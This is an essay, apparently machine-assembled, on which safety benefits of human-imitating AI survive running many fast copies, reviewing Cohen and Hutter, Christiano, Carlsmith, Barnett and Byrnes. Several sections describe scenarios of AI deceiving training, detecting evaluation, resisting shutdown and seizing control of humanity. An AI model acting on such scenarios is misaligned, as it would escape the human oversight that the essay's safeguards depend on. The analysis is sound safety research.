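# Which Safety Benefits of Human-Imitating AI Survive Speed and Scale

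## Imitating people as a safety strategy, and what speed and copies change

In imitation learning, engineers record what people do in many situations, train an AI system to predict what a person would do next, and then let it act on its predictions. Such a system is called an imitator, and the people it learns from are its demonstrators. Imitators interest AI safety researchers because many of their fears are about systems that pick whatever actions score highest against some goal, including actions no person would consider. An imitator doesn't choose actions this way. If it copies people well, it should behave about as well as they do, and human behavior is already familiar to us.

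Software differs awkwardly from people, though, because its owner can run it faster and run more copies of it. In a 2019 forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, AI researcher Michael Cohen asked whether imitations of people could stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. He had in mind a "singleton" (a single authority strong enough to settle matters worldwide) or, failing that, global coordination and preventative policing. He was optimistic because the imitations could run much faster than a person thinks and there could be very many of them. When a commenter asked how many it would take, Cohen said he was pretty sure 7 billion would be enough, based roughly on one watcher for every person alive, and that he could imagine talking himself down to 1,000.

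One ordinary person at a keyboard can't police the world, so this plan needs imitators that are formidable together, but the reason for trusting them is that each one is ordinary. Cohen has still stuck with the underlying idea. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) replies to six arguments that an advanced imitator could cause human extinction.

### How an imitator learns

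In 2019, Cohen proposed collecting the data by putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and audio files, and letting them respond at the keyboard. He suggested happy people who are keen to follow instructions. What they type counts as their actions, and whatever reaches them in between as their observations. A learning algorithm then works out the group's policy, the rule that links what they have seen to what they do. After enough rounds, the operators freeze the policy and start running it.

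In practice, the learner is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. As Cohen and Hutter describe the procedure, the network receives a recorded context and returns a probability for each possible next action. Training then adjusts the parameters so that the action the person actually took becomes slightly more probable. As this is repeated over the whole record, the network's predictions come to resemble what the people in it did.

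The arithmetic of the scoring explains a good deal of the safety hope. Suppose that in some situation people take action *a* with probability *p(a)*, and the imitator gives it probability *q(a)*. The usual penalty for a prediction is −log *q(a)*, and its average works out as

average penalty = H(*p*) + KL(*p*‖*q*), where KL(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p(a)* log [*p(a)*/*q(a)*].

H(*p*) measures how unpredictable the people are, which the imitator cannot change. The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another) is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the imitator minimizes its penalty by matching the human probabilities exactly. If a chess player finds the good move 70% of the time and blunders the other 30%, an imitator that predicts 70/30 has an average penalty of about 0.61, using natural logarithms. An imitator that puts 99% on the good move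 would play better than the person but has a higher penalty, about 1.39.

That is reassuring if the worry is that a machine will surpass the people it learns from, but a perfect imitator would also reproduce those people's lapses, at the same rate.

### Five claimed benefits

The case for imitators draws on five benefits, though hardly anybody claims all of them for the same machine.

1. Human-like values. An imitator should care about roughly what its demonstrators care about. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, lists this among the possible advantages of copying brains. It also records two doubts: a copy good enough to do a job might still be too coarse to carry the values over, and humans are often not that nice.
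2. Refusal of what people would refuse. Ask an imitator to do something monstrous and it should balk where its demonstrators would have balked. Cohen and Hutter lean on this when they observe that very few humans would accept human extinction.
3. Readable reasoning. A language model that has learned from human writing can write out its reasoning in ordinary words before it answers or acts (its chain of thought), and an overseer can read that and object.
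4. A capability ceiling. On this view an imitator is no more able than the people it imitates, so it can't surprise them with plans beyond their grasp. A related safety proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, aims to bound a system's abilities to a "human-like regime", although there the bound is supposed to come from understanding the system much better than engineers understand present ones.
5. A pace and reach that leave time for correction. People work slowly, one at a time and in one place, so others can usually notice a mistake and step in. *Superintelligence 27* gives a version of this for copied brains, which might bring a slower transition to very powerful AI and hence better control. One reason it offers is rather double-edged: such copies might not be qualitatively much better than humans, "just faster and more populous".

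Speed and the number of copies affect some of these benefits more than others. Running an imitator fifty times faster does not by itself change its values, and its chain of thought stays in English, but the imitator no longer works at a human pace.

### Four things that go by the name of imitator

People who argue about whether imitators are safe are often arguing about different systems. One extreme is the exact emulation, a software copy of a particular person's brain. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* describes making one as replicating a human brain in great detail, which nobody has done. The safety argument is simple, because the emulation would refuse to do whatever the person would refuse to do in the same circumstances. But this holds only for a faithful copy, and *Superintelligence 27* notes that people would have less idea how a modified emulation would behave. An emulation's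 reasoning would also be unreadable, since its thoughts would be as private as anyone's or would take the form of simulated neurons firing.

Replace the copied brain with a statistical guess about behaviour and the result is an ideal predictor. This is the system in Cohen's 2019 argument. It starts with a large set of candidate policies, each with some initial weight, and he assumes that the true human policy is among them. Every time the demonstrators act, the predictor multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability which that candidate had given to the action:

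weight after *T* actions ∝ initial weight × *p*(*a*₁) × *p*(*a*₂) × … × *p*(*a*ₜ),

with each probability taken in the light of everything that came before. Candidates that keep being surprised by the demonstrators fade away. Cohen then runs the heaviest survivor. He said openly that this supposes unlimited computation and that any real system would need approximations.

An exchange under *Just Imitate Humans?* between Cohen and David Krueger, who had written his own post on whether imitation learning is unsafe, shows how much the approximations matter. Krueger worried that superhuman planning may be simpler to learn than human planning, with all its shortcuts and limits. Cohen answered that a candidate policy of the form "plan superhumanly towards goal *g*" would have predicted attempts to take over the world, and would lose its weight almost immediately because the demonstrators make no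 such attempts. Krueger called this a very good argument. However, he was picturing a neural network, which he thought might learn in sudden "aha" moments, first learning to plan in general and only later learning the bounded, error-prone planning that people do. The network could be dangerous in between. Cohen's reply seems right for the ideal predictor, but Krueger's point is about the approximations that people will actually run.

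In practice, people run, or at least start from, a language model trained only on human text. It is a neural network of the kind Krueger had in mind, and its record of human behaviour consists of whatever people happened to write down. It doesn't imitate anyone in particular, because the text comes from a vast number of writers in all sorts of moods. Cohen and Hutter intend their argument to apply to learned imitators of this kind. One worry is that a network could hide a scheming sub-program that behaves well only during training. Their second reply to this worry depends on how the network is built, and they say that this reply is not a knockdown argument.

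The last system is the assistant, a language model that has gone through further reward training: its makers adjust it towards outputs that score well, whether or not a person would have produced them. According to Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, this describes all the leading language models of the time. The makers usually keep a tie to the original imitator by subtracting a penalty from the reward, so that the assistant maximises something like

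reward − β × KL(assistant‖imitator),

where β sets how tight the tie is. Cohen and colleagues argue that the tie is not a reliable safeguard. Cohen therefore holds, quite consistently, that pure imitators are probably safe and that the assistants people build out of them may not be. Anyone who quotes his defence of imitators in support of a commercial chatbot has moved it from a system whose training target is human behaviour to one whose training target is, in part, success.

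An argument can fail at any of these steps. The emulation does what one person would do, and the ideal predictor does what the evidence suggests people would do. The text-trained model behaves roughly like the ideal predictor, and the assistant behaves roughly like the text-trained model except where reward training has reinforced different behavior.

### Speed, copies and composition

There are three ways to get more out of a mind of human quality without making it cleverer: run it faster, run many copies at once, or combine the copies into a larger system in which some divide up the work, others check it and others manage the rest. Cohen favoured a flexible hierarchy in which the imitators would decide how to allocate resources and who should report to whom.

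Bostrom's distinction between speed, collective and quality superintelligence closely fits the question of what speed and copies change. *Superintelligence 5* describes a speed superintelligence as one that does what a human does but faster, so that the outside world seems very slow to it. Leo and Pablo's *Collective superintelligence* defines the second kind as a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Their *Quality superintelligence* defines the third as a system at least as fast as a human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". The gap between an animal's mind and a human's gives an idea of the difference.

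Suppose, then, that a company runs 100,000 copies of one imitator at 50 times human speed. In a calendar year they get through

100,000 × 50 = 5,000,000 person-years.

This counts a year of running as a year of a person's life. A person works about 2,000 hours a year, so a copy that never sleeps or takes holidays works more than four times as many hours in a year of running. No copy is cleverer than the person it imitates, but during a supervisor's two-day weekend, each copy runs unsupervised for the equivalent of 100 days, and the whole population completes about 27,000 person-years.

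The same number of person-years can produce different results, however, because speed helps with nearly any task that consists of thinking, while copies help only where the work divides into parts. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a person running at ten times normal speed, who finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side find it only a bit sooner than one. In the company's case, a chain of reasoning that would take one person 500 years, where each step depends on the one before, still takes ten calendar years, and adding another million copies won't shorten it.

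A commenter on the same summary compared four lists of significant advances and concluded that advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. He blamed the scientific community's inability to absorb its own output. Another commenter, who had done early experiments on graphene, thought people had used up the easy problems, and said his own experiments had become much harder within a few years. These are informal estimates and the two explanations are hard to tell apart, but on either one it would be a mistake to expect five million person-years of research to yield five million times what one researcher achieves in a year. Copies of the same imitator have some advantages over a human workforce, such as shared goals, but they probably lack some of the variety of knowledge and approach that makes human groups useful.

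In this example, each copy at 50 times human speed is already a fair candidate for speed superintelligence, and the population might amount to a collective superintelligence if the company organises it well. The capability ceiling rules out only quality superintelligence, and perhaps not for long, since the copies would have five million person-years in which to design a cleverer machine. *Superintelligence 5* reports Bostrom's view that the three forms differ in what they can do directly but that each could eventually lead to the others.

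### One action, one long run, a whole population

"The imitator is safe" can mean at least three things. Suppose a manager orders a copy to falsify a bridge's safety records. For one action, "safe" means that the copy will refuse. For one long run, it means that the copy will keep refusing for as long as it operates, even if the order is repeated in milder wording or the copy has grown used to small compromises over months of work. For the population, it means that with 100,000 copies at work, nobody gets a falsified record from any of them.

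The population claim can fail even if no single copy does anything its demonstrator would have been ashamed of. For example, one copy might round a figure, another might leave out an odd reading, and a third might write an optimistic summary of what it received. The population claim can also hold when the claim about one action fails, if other copies catch the one that misbehaves. This is part of the appeal of a carefully governed society of emulations.

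The evidence that an imitator will act like a person is weaker for long runs than for single actions, and weakest for large populations of copies. Training scores one action at a time, in contexts that real people faced, so it gives the most direct evidence about single actions. In a long run, the imitator increasingly responds to situations it created, and small departures from human behaviour can lead it into situations that the human record barely covers. At 50 times human speed, it accumulates 50 years of experience in one calendar year, which is longer than most careers. There is hardly any record relevant to a population of copies, because demonstrators have worked in large organisations but never in one staffed by 100,000 versions of themselves.

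## The view that human dispositions keep imitators safe

Cohen and Hutter base the most optimistic case for imitators on a claim about human character and the fact that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity. However, there is no record of how a population of copies behaves.

### The argument's two limbs

Cohen and Hutter consider a disaster in which an imitator gains so much control that everyone else is defenceless, then kills everyone or lets everyone die. No human has ever gained that much control, so an imitator that did would be doing something no human has done. Very few humans with such control would accept extinction, so an imitator that then allowed it would depart from its demonstrators a second time.

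The argument is strongest as a point about training. Engineers train an imitator to be indistinguishable from a person, and a more powerful learner should get closer to that goal. Anyone who predicts catastrophe from an advanced imitator therefore needs to explain how such a capable learner became very bad at the one thing its training rewards. Cohen and Hutter ask for every step of that explanation to be highly rigorous.

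The claim about control is a fact about what people have done, whereas the claim about extinction is a prediction of what they would do with power that nobody has had. An obvious reply to the first is that nobody has had the power to do otherwise. If the prediction is right, it still helps in cases where the claim about control gives no protection, for instance if governments simply handed the world over to a large population of copies.

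If very few people would accept extinction, some still would. Suppose the share is one person in 10,000. One copy each of a million different people would include about 100 that would accept extinction, although each of those would have to overcome all the others. If the million copies were all of one randomly chosen person, probably none would accept it, but there is a one in 10,000 chance that all of them would.

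The conclusion is also narrow. People have committed fraud, started wars and run dictatorships, and a faithful imitator might do any of these. A group of copies that ruled over everyone and kept them alive would be a catastrophe by most standards, but the second part of the argument doesn't address that possibility. The argument as Cohen and Hutter state it also doesn't cover extinction by a route that needs no control, such as an engineered disease, though the point about character still gives some reason to doubt that imitators would cause it. Cohen and Hutter use their conclusion to argue that regulators should restrict artificial agents that plan over the long term, and can safely treat imitators differently.

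### The objection that optimal planning is simpler

Of the six arguments that Cohen and Hutter answer, one comes from Krueger's 2019 post, and they call it the Simplicity of Optimality Argument:

1. "Achieve X as well as possible" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would".
2. At some point the learner will therefore find that the simplest description of some recorded human actions is that they achieve X optimally.
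3. When it has to act in a similar situation, it will pursue X in the optimal way and ignore how a human would do it.
4. The optimal way to secure X usually involves taking control of humanity, so that every available resource can go towards X.

Cohen and Hutter reject step 3 even if step 2 is true. A predictor has to account for the whole record, and most of the record is plainly human. The dangerous rule would have to be something like "do what a human would do, except in situations A, B and C, where you do whatever is optimal for X, Y and Z", which is longer than the rule without the exceptions. In a common formal version of Occam's razor, each extra bit in a rule's description halves its starting weight, so if the exceptions take 40 bits to describe, the rule with them starts with about a trillionth of the weight of the rule without them. That ratio stays the same if both rules predict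 the recorded actions equally well.

They also reject step 2, because they think Krueger's argument conflates two senses of competence. Plenty of human behaviour is competent in the ordinary sense of being sensible, effective and directed at a goal. Step 4 requires a different sense, in which competence means seizing the world just to be sure of succeeding. No human has behaved that way in any context, and even people who spend hours on the wording of a paper are easy to distinguish from something that would. Cohen and Hutter also doubt that engineers could accidentally train on a record of only optimal actions, because people can't generally recognise which actions are optimal and so probably couldn't compile one.

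A messier version of the worry is that the two rules are so similar that a real network learns the wrong one by accident. Their answer is that training scores each explanation by how well it fits the data, so an advanced learner that is nearly right will make a small correction if that improves the fit. This seems right wherever the wrong rule fits the data worse. It also partly answers Krueger's fear of a dangerous phase in the middle of training, since during that phase engineers only score the network's predictions and don't act on them.

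This defence is weaker for situations that no demonstrator ever met. There is no record of human behaviour in those situations, so the human rule and the patched rule fit the record equally well, and the defence depends entirely on the human rule being simpler. A copy that runs for decades of its own time alongside other copies will meet many such situations.

### The objection that an imitator could hide a schemer

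The Deceptive Alignment Argument adapts a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues about AI systems that develop goals of their own during training. Suppose engineers train a neural network to imitate people. They might get a network that works out what a human would do and reports it. Or they might get one that contains a "subagent", a part that makes plans in pursuit of its own goal. The subagent understands that it is inside a program running on a machine on Earth, that training will alter it if the network predicts badly, and that its outputs will affect the world once training is over. To survive unaltered, it makes sure the network imitates well during training, and it takes control afterwards. Both networks get the same training score, so the engineers can't use the score to tell which one they have.

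Cohen and Hutter first point out that the 2019 paper's examples all concern reward training. Hubinger and his colleagues also claimed only that deception might happen. The adapted argument still deserves an answer, and Cohen and Hutter give two.

If a subagent appears at all, it appears because it helps the network predict people. To do that, it needs to know a great deal about the outside world, but it doesn't need to believe that its own outputs change that world, and it never observes them doing so during training. It could predict just as well if it believed that the world ended after each prediction. To believe that its outputs change the world, it would also need some view about which part of the world it is. Cohen and Hutter argue that knowing more physics wouldn't settle this question, and that existing planning programs work without any such view.

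I suspect that this answer is weaker for language models than for imitators in general, because human writing contains long descriptions of how people train language models. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* cites recent evidence that AI systems can detect evaluation, and possibly training, and adjust their behaviour accordingly. This evidence makes it harder to treat the beliefs as exotic, though it doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter if those systems have gone through reward training, which their argument excludes.

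Their other answer is that the subagent would tend not to survive training. To imitate well during training, the network must contain a part that computes what a human would do, which they call the subimitator. The subagent then has nothing to do except approve the subimitator's output. They say a rock could do that job, and that training should tend to replace the subagent with something equally inert or put its parameters to better use in spotting exceptions. The subagent also can't easily defend itself, because each training step pushes on many parameters at once, and it can't steer all those pushes to zero when its only acceptable move is to approve.

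The same parameters might handle both imitation and scheming. Cohen and Hutter compare this to a network that learns to name the subject of a picture and the artist of a piece of music. If the engineers stop giving it music, its skill with music will decay as the parameters adapt to pictures. They expect scheming to decay in the same way, though this is the reply that depends on the network's design. The speed of the decay also matters, because if any scheming remains when the engineers stop training, they will copy it with the rest of the network.

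The first of the remaining four is the Attention Director Argument, in which a part of the predictor that decides what to think about seizes resources to predict better. In the Cartesian Demon Argument, the predictor takes seriously the idea that distant intelligent beings are supplying its data. In the Character Destiny Argument, an imitator comes to believe it is in a story about a superintelligence and plays the part. In the Rational Subroutine Argument, anything able to simulate human planning contains a planner, which will plan for itself.

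### A theorem about unlikely events

The arguments so far are about what is plausible, but there is a proof for a different kind of imitator. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes a learner that never stops training. It acts when it is confident about what the demonstrator might do, and otherwise lets the demonstrator decide.

The imitator weighs candidate policies much as the ideal predictor does, but it keeps a set of heavily weighted candidates instead of running only the heaviest. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any candidate in the set gives it. Suppose two candidates remain. One gives 90% to turning left and 10% to turning right, and the other gives 60% to left and 40% to right. The imitator turns left with probability 60%, turns right with probability 10%, and asks for help with the remaining 30%.

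In the paper's toy example, the demonstrator works at an expensive travel agency and chooses what sort of restaurant to recommend to each of its fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their taste. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

The main safety result, which the paper calls Preserving Unlikeliness, is this (in slightly simplified notation):

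P_im(B and E) ≤ t²s / [ log( t²s / (27 P_dem(B)) ) − 3 log log( 1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / (3 P_dem(B)^(1/3)) ) ]³

where s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The symbols have these meanings:

- *B* is any bad event that consists of particular actions and observations during the first *t* steps.
- P_dem(B) is the probability of *B* if the demonstrator had taken every action.
- *E* is the event that the demonstrator's true policy always stays in the set of heavy candidates.
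- P_im(B and E) is the probability that *B* and *E* both happen when the imitator is running.
- |A| is the number of actions available at each step.
- *w* is the weight that the imitator gave to the true policy at the start.
- α is a cutoff between 0 and 1. A candidate counts as heavy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it. *E* has probability at least 1 − α/*w*.
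- log is the natural logarithm.

The right-hand side approaches zero as P_dem(B) does, so an event that would have been unlikely enough with the demonstrator in charge is also unlikely with the imitator in charge.

While the true policy is in the heavy set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would, because it uses the lowest probability that any policy in the set gives that action. Asking for help can raise the total probability of an action slightly, to at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's, where θ is the probability of asking at that step. Over a long run these factors multiply, but θ tends to fall as the imitator learns, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most *s*.

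### A million copies and one slow demonstrator

The theorem concerns a single history in which each action follows the one before. The most generous way to apply it to a population of copies is to put all their actions into one queue and let every copy learn from every answer. A million copies that each act once a second for a day give *t* = 86.4 billion. If there are only two possible actions, the imitator's starting weight on the truth is one half, and α is 0.01, then *s* is 120 million and *E* has probability at least 98%.

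Rearranging the inequality shows that the bound drops below 1, and so tells us anything at all, only if

P_dem(B) < exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)),

which here is about exp(−9.6 billion). Nobody could ever establish that a person's chance of doing something is that small. With one copy instead of a million the exponent would be 10,000 times smaller, which is still hopeless. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the travel agency did far better than its own guarantee required, so the calculation isn't evidence that a million copies would misbehave. It just means that the theorem gives no useful assurance that they wouldn't.

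The one exception is something the demonstrator would *never* do. P_dem(B) is then exactly zero, and multiplying it by any number of factors still gives zero, so the imitator will never do it either, over any number of steps, provided that *E* holds.

The comparison is also strange at this scale, because P_dem(B) is the chance of a bad event if the demonstrator had acted throughout, and no person could take 86.4 billion actions in a day. The mathematics still holds, since it only needs a rule that assigns probabilities to actions after any history. But our knowledge of how likely people are to do terrible things comes from watching them live at human speed, and we have no comparable knowledge of a person who makes a million decisions a second.

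Answering the copies' questions could take a very large number of people. At the travel agency's average rate, a million copies each acting once a second would send about 15,000 questions a second. If a person needs one minute to answer each, roughly 890,000 people would have to be answering at any moment. The rate should fall as the copies learn, especially if they pool what they learn, but it rises again whenever they meet something new. A copy running at 50 times human speed also loses 50 minutes of its own time for every minute a person takes to answer. An operator in a hurry could let the copies act without an answer, which removes a step the proof depends on, or have another imitator answer, which would need its own safety argument.

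Waiting causes a subtler problem. The theorem assumes that the environment is "fair", meaning it responds the same way to an action whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. A customer who gets one reply instantly and the next after ten minutes can guess which came from a person, and if customers treat the two differently, the assumption fails.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the list of candidates has to include the demonstrator's true policy, which they call infeasible in many contexts, and that choosing α well requires an estimate of *w*, which they can't say how to make. They hope that an imitator would also keep bad events unlikely if its list included a good enough approximation of the true policy, but they don't prove it.

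### When the best imitation is to fail

The theorem also assumes that the imitator and the demonstrator choose from the same list of actions, so the imitator can do whatever the demonstrator can. Real machines and people have different abilities, and *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, shows the difficulty this causes.

Christiano describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. He sees the attraction of a system that "never does anything you wouldn't do". It won't carry out an elaborate plot to take over the world unless its user would, and he calls this protection exceptionally simple and robust. He also thinks several common objections can be answered. For example, if people are bad at controlling a robot by hand, the robot could learn from a person who already has help from another AI.

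His real objection rests on an example. A person stacks blocks successfully 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and the pile collapses in the other 5% of trials. A robot learning from this person can also stack the blocks, but it needs 10 seconds. It can easily knock them over. What is the robot's best imitation of the person?

The robot that best imitates the person fails every time. Let *q* be the probability that the robot fails. The person never stacks the blocks slowly, so failure is the only outcome the two can share, and the probability that they match on independent trials is 0.05 × *q*. This is highest when *q* = 1. Part of the usual training penalty comes from the robot's inability to stack quickly and can't be reduced. The rest falls as the robot fails more often. Other natural measures of resemblance give the same result.

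Everyone wants the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which the person never does. Christiano concludes that we have no guarantee that an imitator will do only what we would do, and that we shouldn't even want one. The imitator's behavior will depend on how it approximates behavior it cannot reproduce.

The robot that drops blocks weakens the broader hope that a good imitator will be roughly as reliable as its demonstrator. It doesn't weaken Cohen and Hutter's claim about extinction, because dropping blocks poses no risk of takeover. Suppose an engineer usually checks a suspicious reading by walking over to the instrument, but occasionally signs the form without looking. An imitator that can't walk could end up always signing without looking, and because every copy lacks the same ability, another copy would probably do the same.

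Christiano suggests falling back on maximisation, for instance by having someone rate how well each action carries out the intended behaviour and training the system to score highly. He calls this sensible and says it was the only response people really understood at the time. But it moves the system towards reward training that is tied to the original imitator, and Cohen and colleagues distrust that tie.

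### Refusal without human-like motives

If exact imitation is unattainable and sometimes undesirable, perhaps safety requires less. Joe Carlsmith's November 2025 essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues for a much weaker requirement. Carlsmith joined Anthropic after writing the essay and speaks only for himself in it. He was replying to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that current methods will produce AIs with a mix of strange, inhuman motives, that the world such an AI would most want is worthless by human standards, and that a superintelligent one would get the world it wants.

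Carlsmith finds it plausible that the AI's motives will be strange, but he denies that this is enough for disaster. Strange motives would be enough if engineers were building an AI to pursue its own long-term goals as hard as possible, because even a small flaw in those goals could then ruin everything. He thinks engineers should instead build AIs that follow instructions and reject "rogue" options, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power. The motives that matter most for this are about actions themselves rather than their consequences. For example, an honest person, in his sense, refuses to tell a lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later.

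He illustrates how much error this allows with two AIs, one that cares about honesty and one that cares about "schmonesty", an alien concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation where it could do serious harm, and in a way that leads it to seek power. Two people can disagree about honesty in far-fetched cases and both be trustworthy in all the situations they will ever face. Similarly, an image classifier can recognise cats well enough in unfamiliar photographs even if its idea of the most cat-like image possible would look bizarre to us, and refusing a rogue option is more like recognising a cat than like searching for that image.

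I find this persuasive as a reply to the claim that *any* strangeness is fatal. Carlsmith says he has not seen a good argument that slightly wrong criteria for refusal usually lead to catastrophe, and he would like to see someone try to make one. But the reply depends on the AI refusing reliably, and he names two ways this could fail. An AI working hard towards a distant goal may find a route that its refusals don't cover (the "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem), or the AI may give too little weight to refusing when a lot is at stake.

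He doesn't think making refusals absolute would solve the problem, because an AI with infinite aversion to lying might do nothing except minimise the chance that something it does counts as a lie. His best guess is that refusals need finite weight. That may well be right for one AI, but it fits poorly with the theorem, whose guarantee holds at unlimited scale only for things the demonstrator would never do. A refusal of finite weight could in principle be outweighed, and a large population would have many more occasions on which that might happen.

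Carlsmith has a partial answer to this. If a few instances go rogue on especially odd inputs, he expects people to be able to call on the vast majority of the others for help. This works if the failures are scattered, but not if one odd input makes all the instances fail in the same way.

His optimism is mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict and whose work people can still check. Strange motives make it harder to predict how an AI will behave the first time it has a real chance to go rogue, and the chance itself may change its behaviour, somewhat as power corrupts people. The AI might also have behaved well only to mislead its testers. More human-like AIs must cope with unfamiliar situations too, since, as Carlsmith notes in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, AIs guided by concepts such as honesty will probably face decisions very different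 from those people are used to. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien drives to turn down power over humans, and he thinks a key goal of research by earlier AIs should be to find an alternative.

In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith used the example of an emulated person to explain what he hopes for instead. Developers would get to know the person well before giving them a high-stakes job, and wouldn't give them an intelligence-enhancing drug on the same day. An audience member objected that companies might do just that. For example, a company might invent a new kind of AI one week and want a million copies in charge of its research as soon as possible, because a rival had stolen the previous system. Carlsmith agreed that a new design would be a great reason to worry that the old safety methods would stop working. He added that even without a new design,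 scheming might start when an AI's ability jumps.

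## The view that limited ability, not good disposition, did the work

If scheming might start when an AI's ability jumps, then some of its earlier good behaviour may have come from being unable to do much harm. The same suspicion is partly right about the safety case for imitators. Cohen and Hutter's claim that an imitator would not take control of humanity depends on its ability being limited. Limited ability is not needed for their claim that it would not accept human extinction, or for the more general hope that an imitator will have roughly the values of the people it copies.

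### Unwilling or unable

Matthew Barnett raised this objection in April 2024, commenting on an Effective Altruism Forum post in which Vasco Grilo linked to an early version of Cohen and Hutter's paper. Barnett agreed that imitators are probably safe but found the argument weak. He pointed out that nobody has ever gained total control over humanity because nobody has ever been able to, so we have no data on what people would do if they suddenly could.

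A little probability makes the point exact. Let *w* be the share of people who would take total control if they had the chance, and *n* the number of people in history who have had it. If their choices were independent, the probability that nobody would have taken control by now is

P(no takeover) = (1 − *w*)ⁿ.

When *n* is zero, this equals 1 whatever *w* is. We would expect exactly the history we have had whether people were unwilling or unable, so that history is not evidence for one over the other. If ten people had had the chance and all had declined, we could have learned something, because the probability of that would be about one in a thousand if *w* were 50%.

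There is a little evidence from people who have had chances to seize power on a smaller scale. Some generals who could have overthrown their governments did so, and others did not. Among people who get close to taking over a country, the share willing to do it is clearly well above zero. But they are an unusual sample, because people with no interest in power rarely get near it.

Cohen and Hutter's claim about control gives less protection than it seems to. An imitator won't take over while its situation resembles ones people have been in, but it couldn't take over in those situations anyway. Once it has an opportunity to take over that no person ever had, nothing in the record of human behavior indicates that it would decline.

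The claim about extinction survives because it was a prediction about what people would do with total control. Barnett was "pretty confident" that the vast majority wouldn't want extinction. He objected only to treating this as a finding backed by thousands of years of evidence. In support of the prediction, Grilo argued that people largely want power in order to win praise, and nobody would be left to give it after extinction. This is a decent argument against killing everyone, but it gives a tyrant who wants praise no particular reason to leave people free.

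Another commenter objected that some people want extinction, or at least mass death, and named radical environmentalists and religious extremists among others. Grilo answered that such groups won't train the most powerful models, and that few people who call for a smaller population would kill anyone to get it. His first answer works if each developer picks its demonstrators. It works less well for a model trained on a vast body of human text, which may include extremists' writing that a user could ask the model to continue.

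Barnett himself thought imitators were safe because he doubted that imitation would give an AI "godlike powers". He did not find this very comforting. He wrote that there are countless ways to make an AI safe by keeping it weak, and relying on weakness alone seemed to him an unsound long-term strategy.

### How far ordinary people pursue power

Grilo tried to defend the claim about control by arguing that people's motives would stop them long before they controlled humanity. He suggested that a random person given $10 million would at best invest it in ordinary funds, and would feel little desire to take risks to turn it into $10 trillion. In his argument, a good imitator would have the same limited ambition, so it would never come close to controlling humanity. This is better evidence than the absence of world rulers, because many people have had $10 million and we can look at what they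 did with it.

Barnett accepted that a good imitator would probably value each further dollar less and therefore avoid very large risks. But he thought many people would take $10 trillion without the broad consent of others if they could get it and spend it without penalty. He would have been surprised if fewer than 10% of people would do this, and very surprised if fewer than 1% would. Neither man had data, and they were answering different questions, since Grilo's person has to gamble for the money while Barnett's only has to accept it. Diminishing returns give people a good reason not to gamble, but restrain them much less when the prize is safe. A more capable agent, or a large group of agents, can often get the same prize at lower risk, so the restraint Grilo described also depends partly on limited ability.

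Barnett added that an agent without diminishing returns wouldn't be much of a threat either, because it would keep making risky bets until it lost everything. Suppose an agent repeatedly bets all its wealth, double or nothing, with a 51% chance of winning each time. After 20 bets its expected wealth has risen by about half, but the chance that it still has any money is about one in 700,000. This is reassuring about a single agent, but in a population of a million that bet independently, one or two would survive on average, each with about a million times its starting wealth.

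Grilo also expected an imitator to acquire power gradually, because people usually do and a sudden leap would be out of character. Barnett replied that people acquire power gradually because they can't do it any faster, and that some would improve their own abilities explosively if they had the means. Even if Grilo is right about character, the imitator's pace would be human only relative to the speed at which it runs. A copy running at 50 times human speed could complete a 25-year climb to power in as little as six months, although it would often have to wait for slower people to respond.

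Grilo's remaining reply was that there would be many imitators. New inventions have historically spread through the economy, so he thought it very unlikely that one imitator would suddenly gain control over all other AIs and humans. Barnett agreed, and said this supported his own view. An imitator that can't take control because others hold it back is safe because it lacks power, whatever its motives.

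They disagreed more about the distant future than the near one. Grilo quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who observes that every generation expects to lose control to its descendants and doesn't usually regard this as a catastrophe. Barnett agreed with Hanson but expected humans to become an ever smaller part of a world full of AIs, like hunter-gatherers next to industrial societies. He said he was "not so much worried" about the short and medium term. But fast copies could bring the distant future much closer, so the distinction between near and distant depends on how fast the AIs run.

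### Two sources of impressive ability

Barnett separates good motives from limited ability and attributes the safety benefits to limited ability. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, February 2026) gives a reason to think the two can't be separated in an imitator. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who works mainly on the risks of AI that learns the way a brain does, wrote the essay as a conversation with a fictional optimist. "ASI" is artificial superintelligence, and a "ruthless sociopath" is an agent that lies, cheats and steals whenever that benefits it, and doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies.

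Byrnes begins by arguing that an AI that founds a company and runs it for years, or comes up with a new scientific paradigm, can't be choosing its actions at random. It must have some way of finding the very rare actions that work, and he thinks only two ways succeed in practice.

One is goal-directed search, which Byrnes calls consequentialism. The AI has something like desires about how the future turns out, and it searches for actions that will fulfil them. The search includes nasty actions along with nice ones unless programmers find a way to prevent this, and Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how. If the goal is for a person to be happy, the AI may choose to drug them by force. If the programmers penalise lying, the AI may learn only to avoid getting caught.

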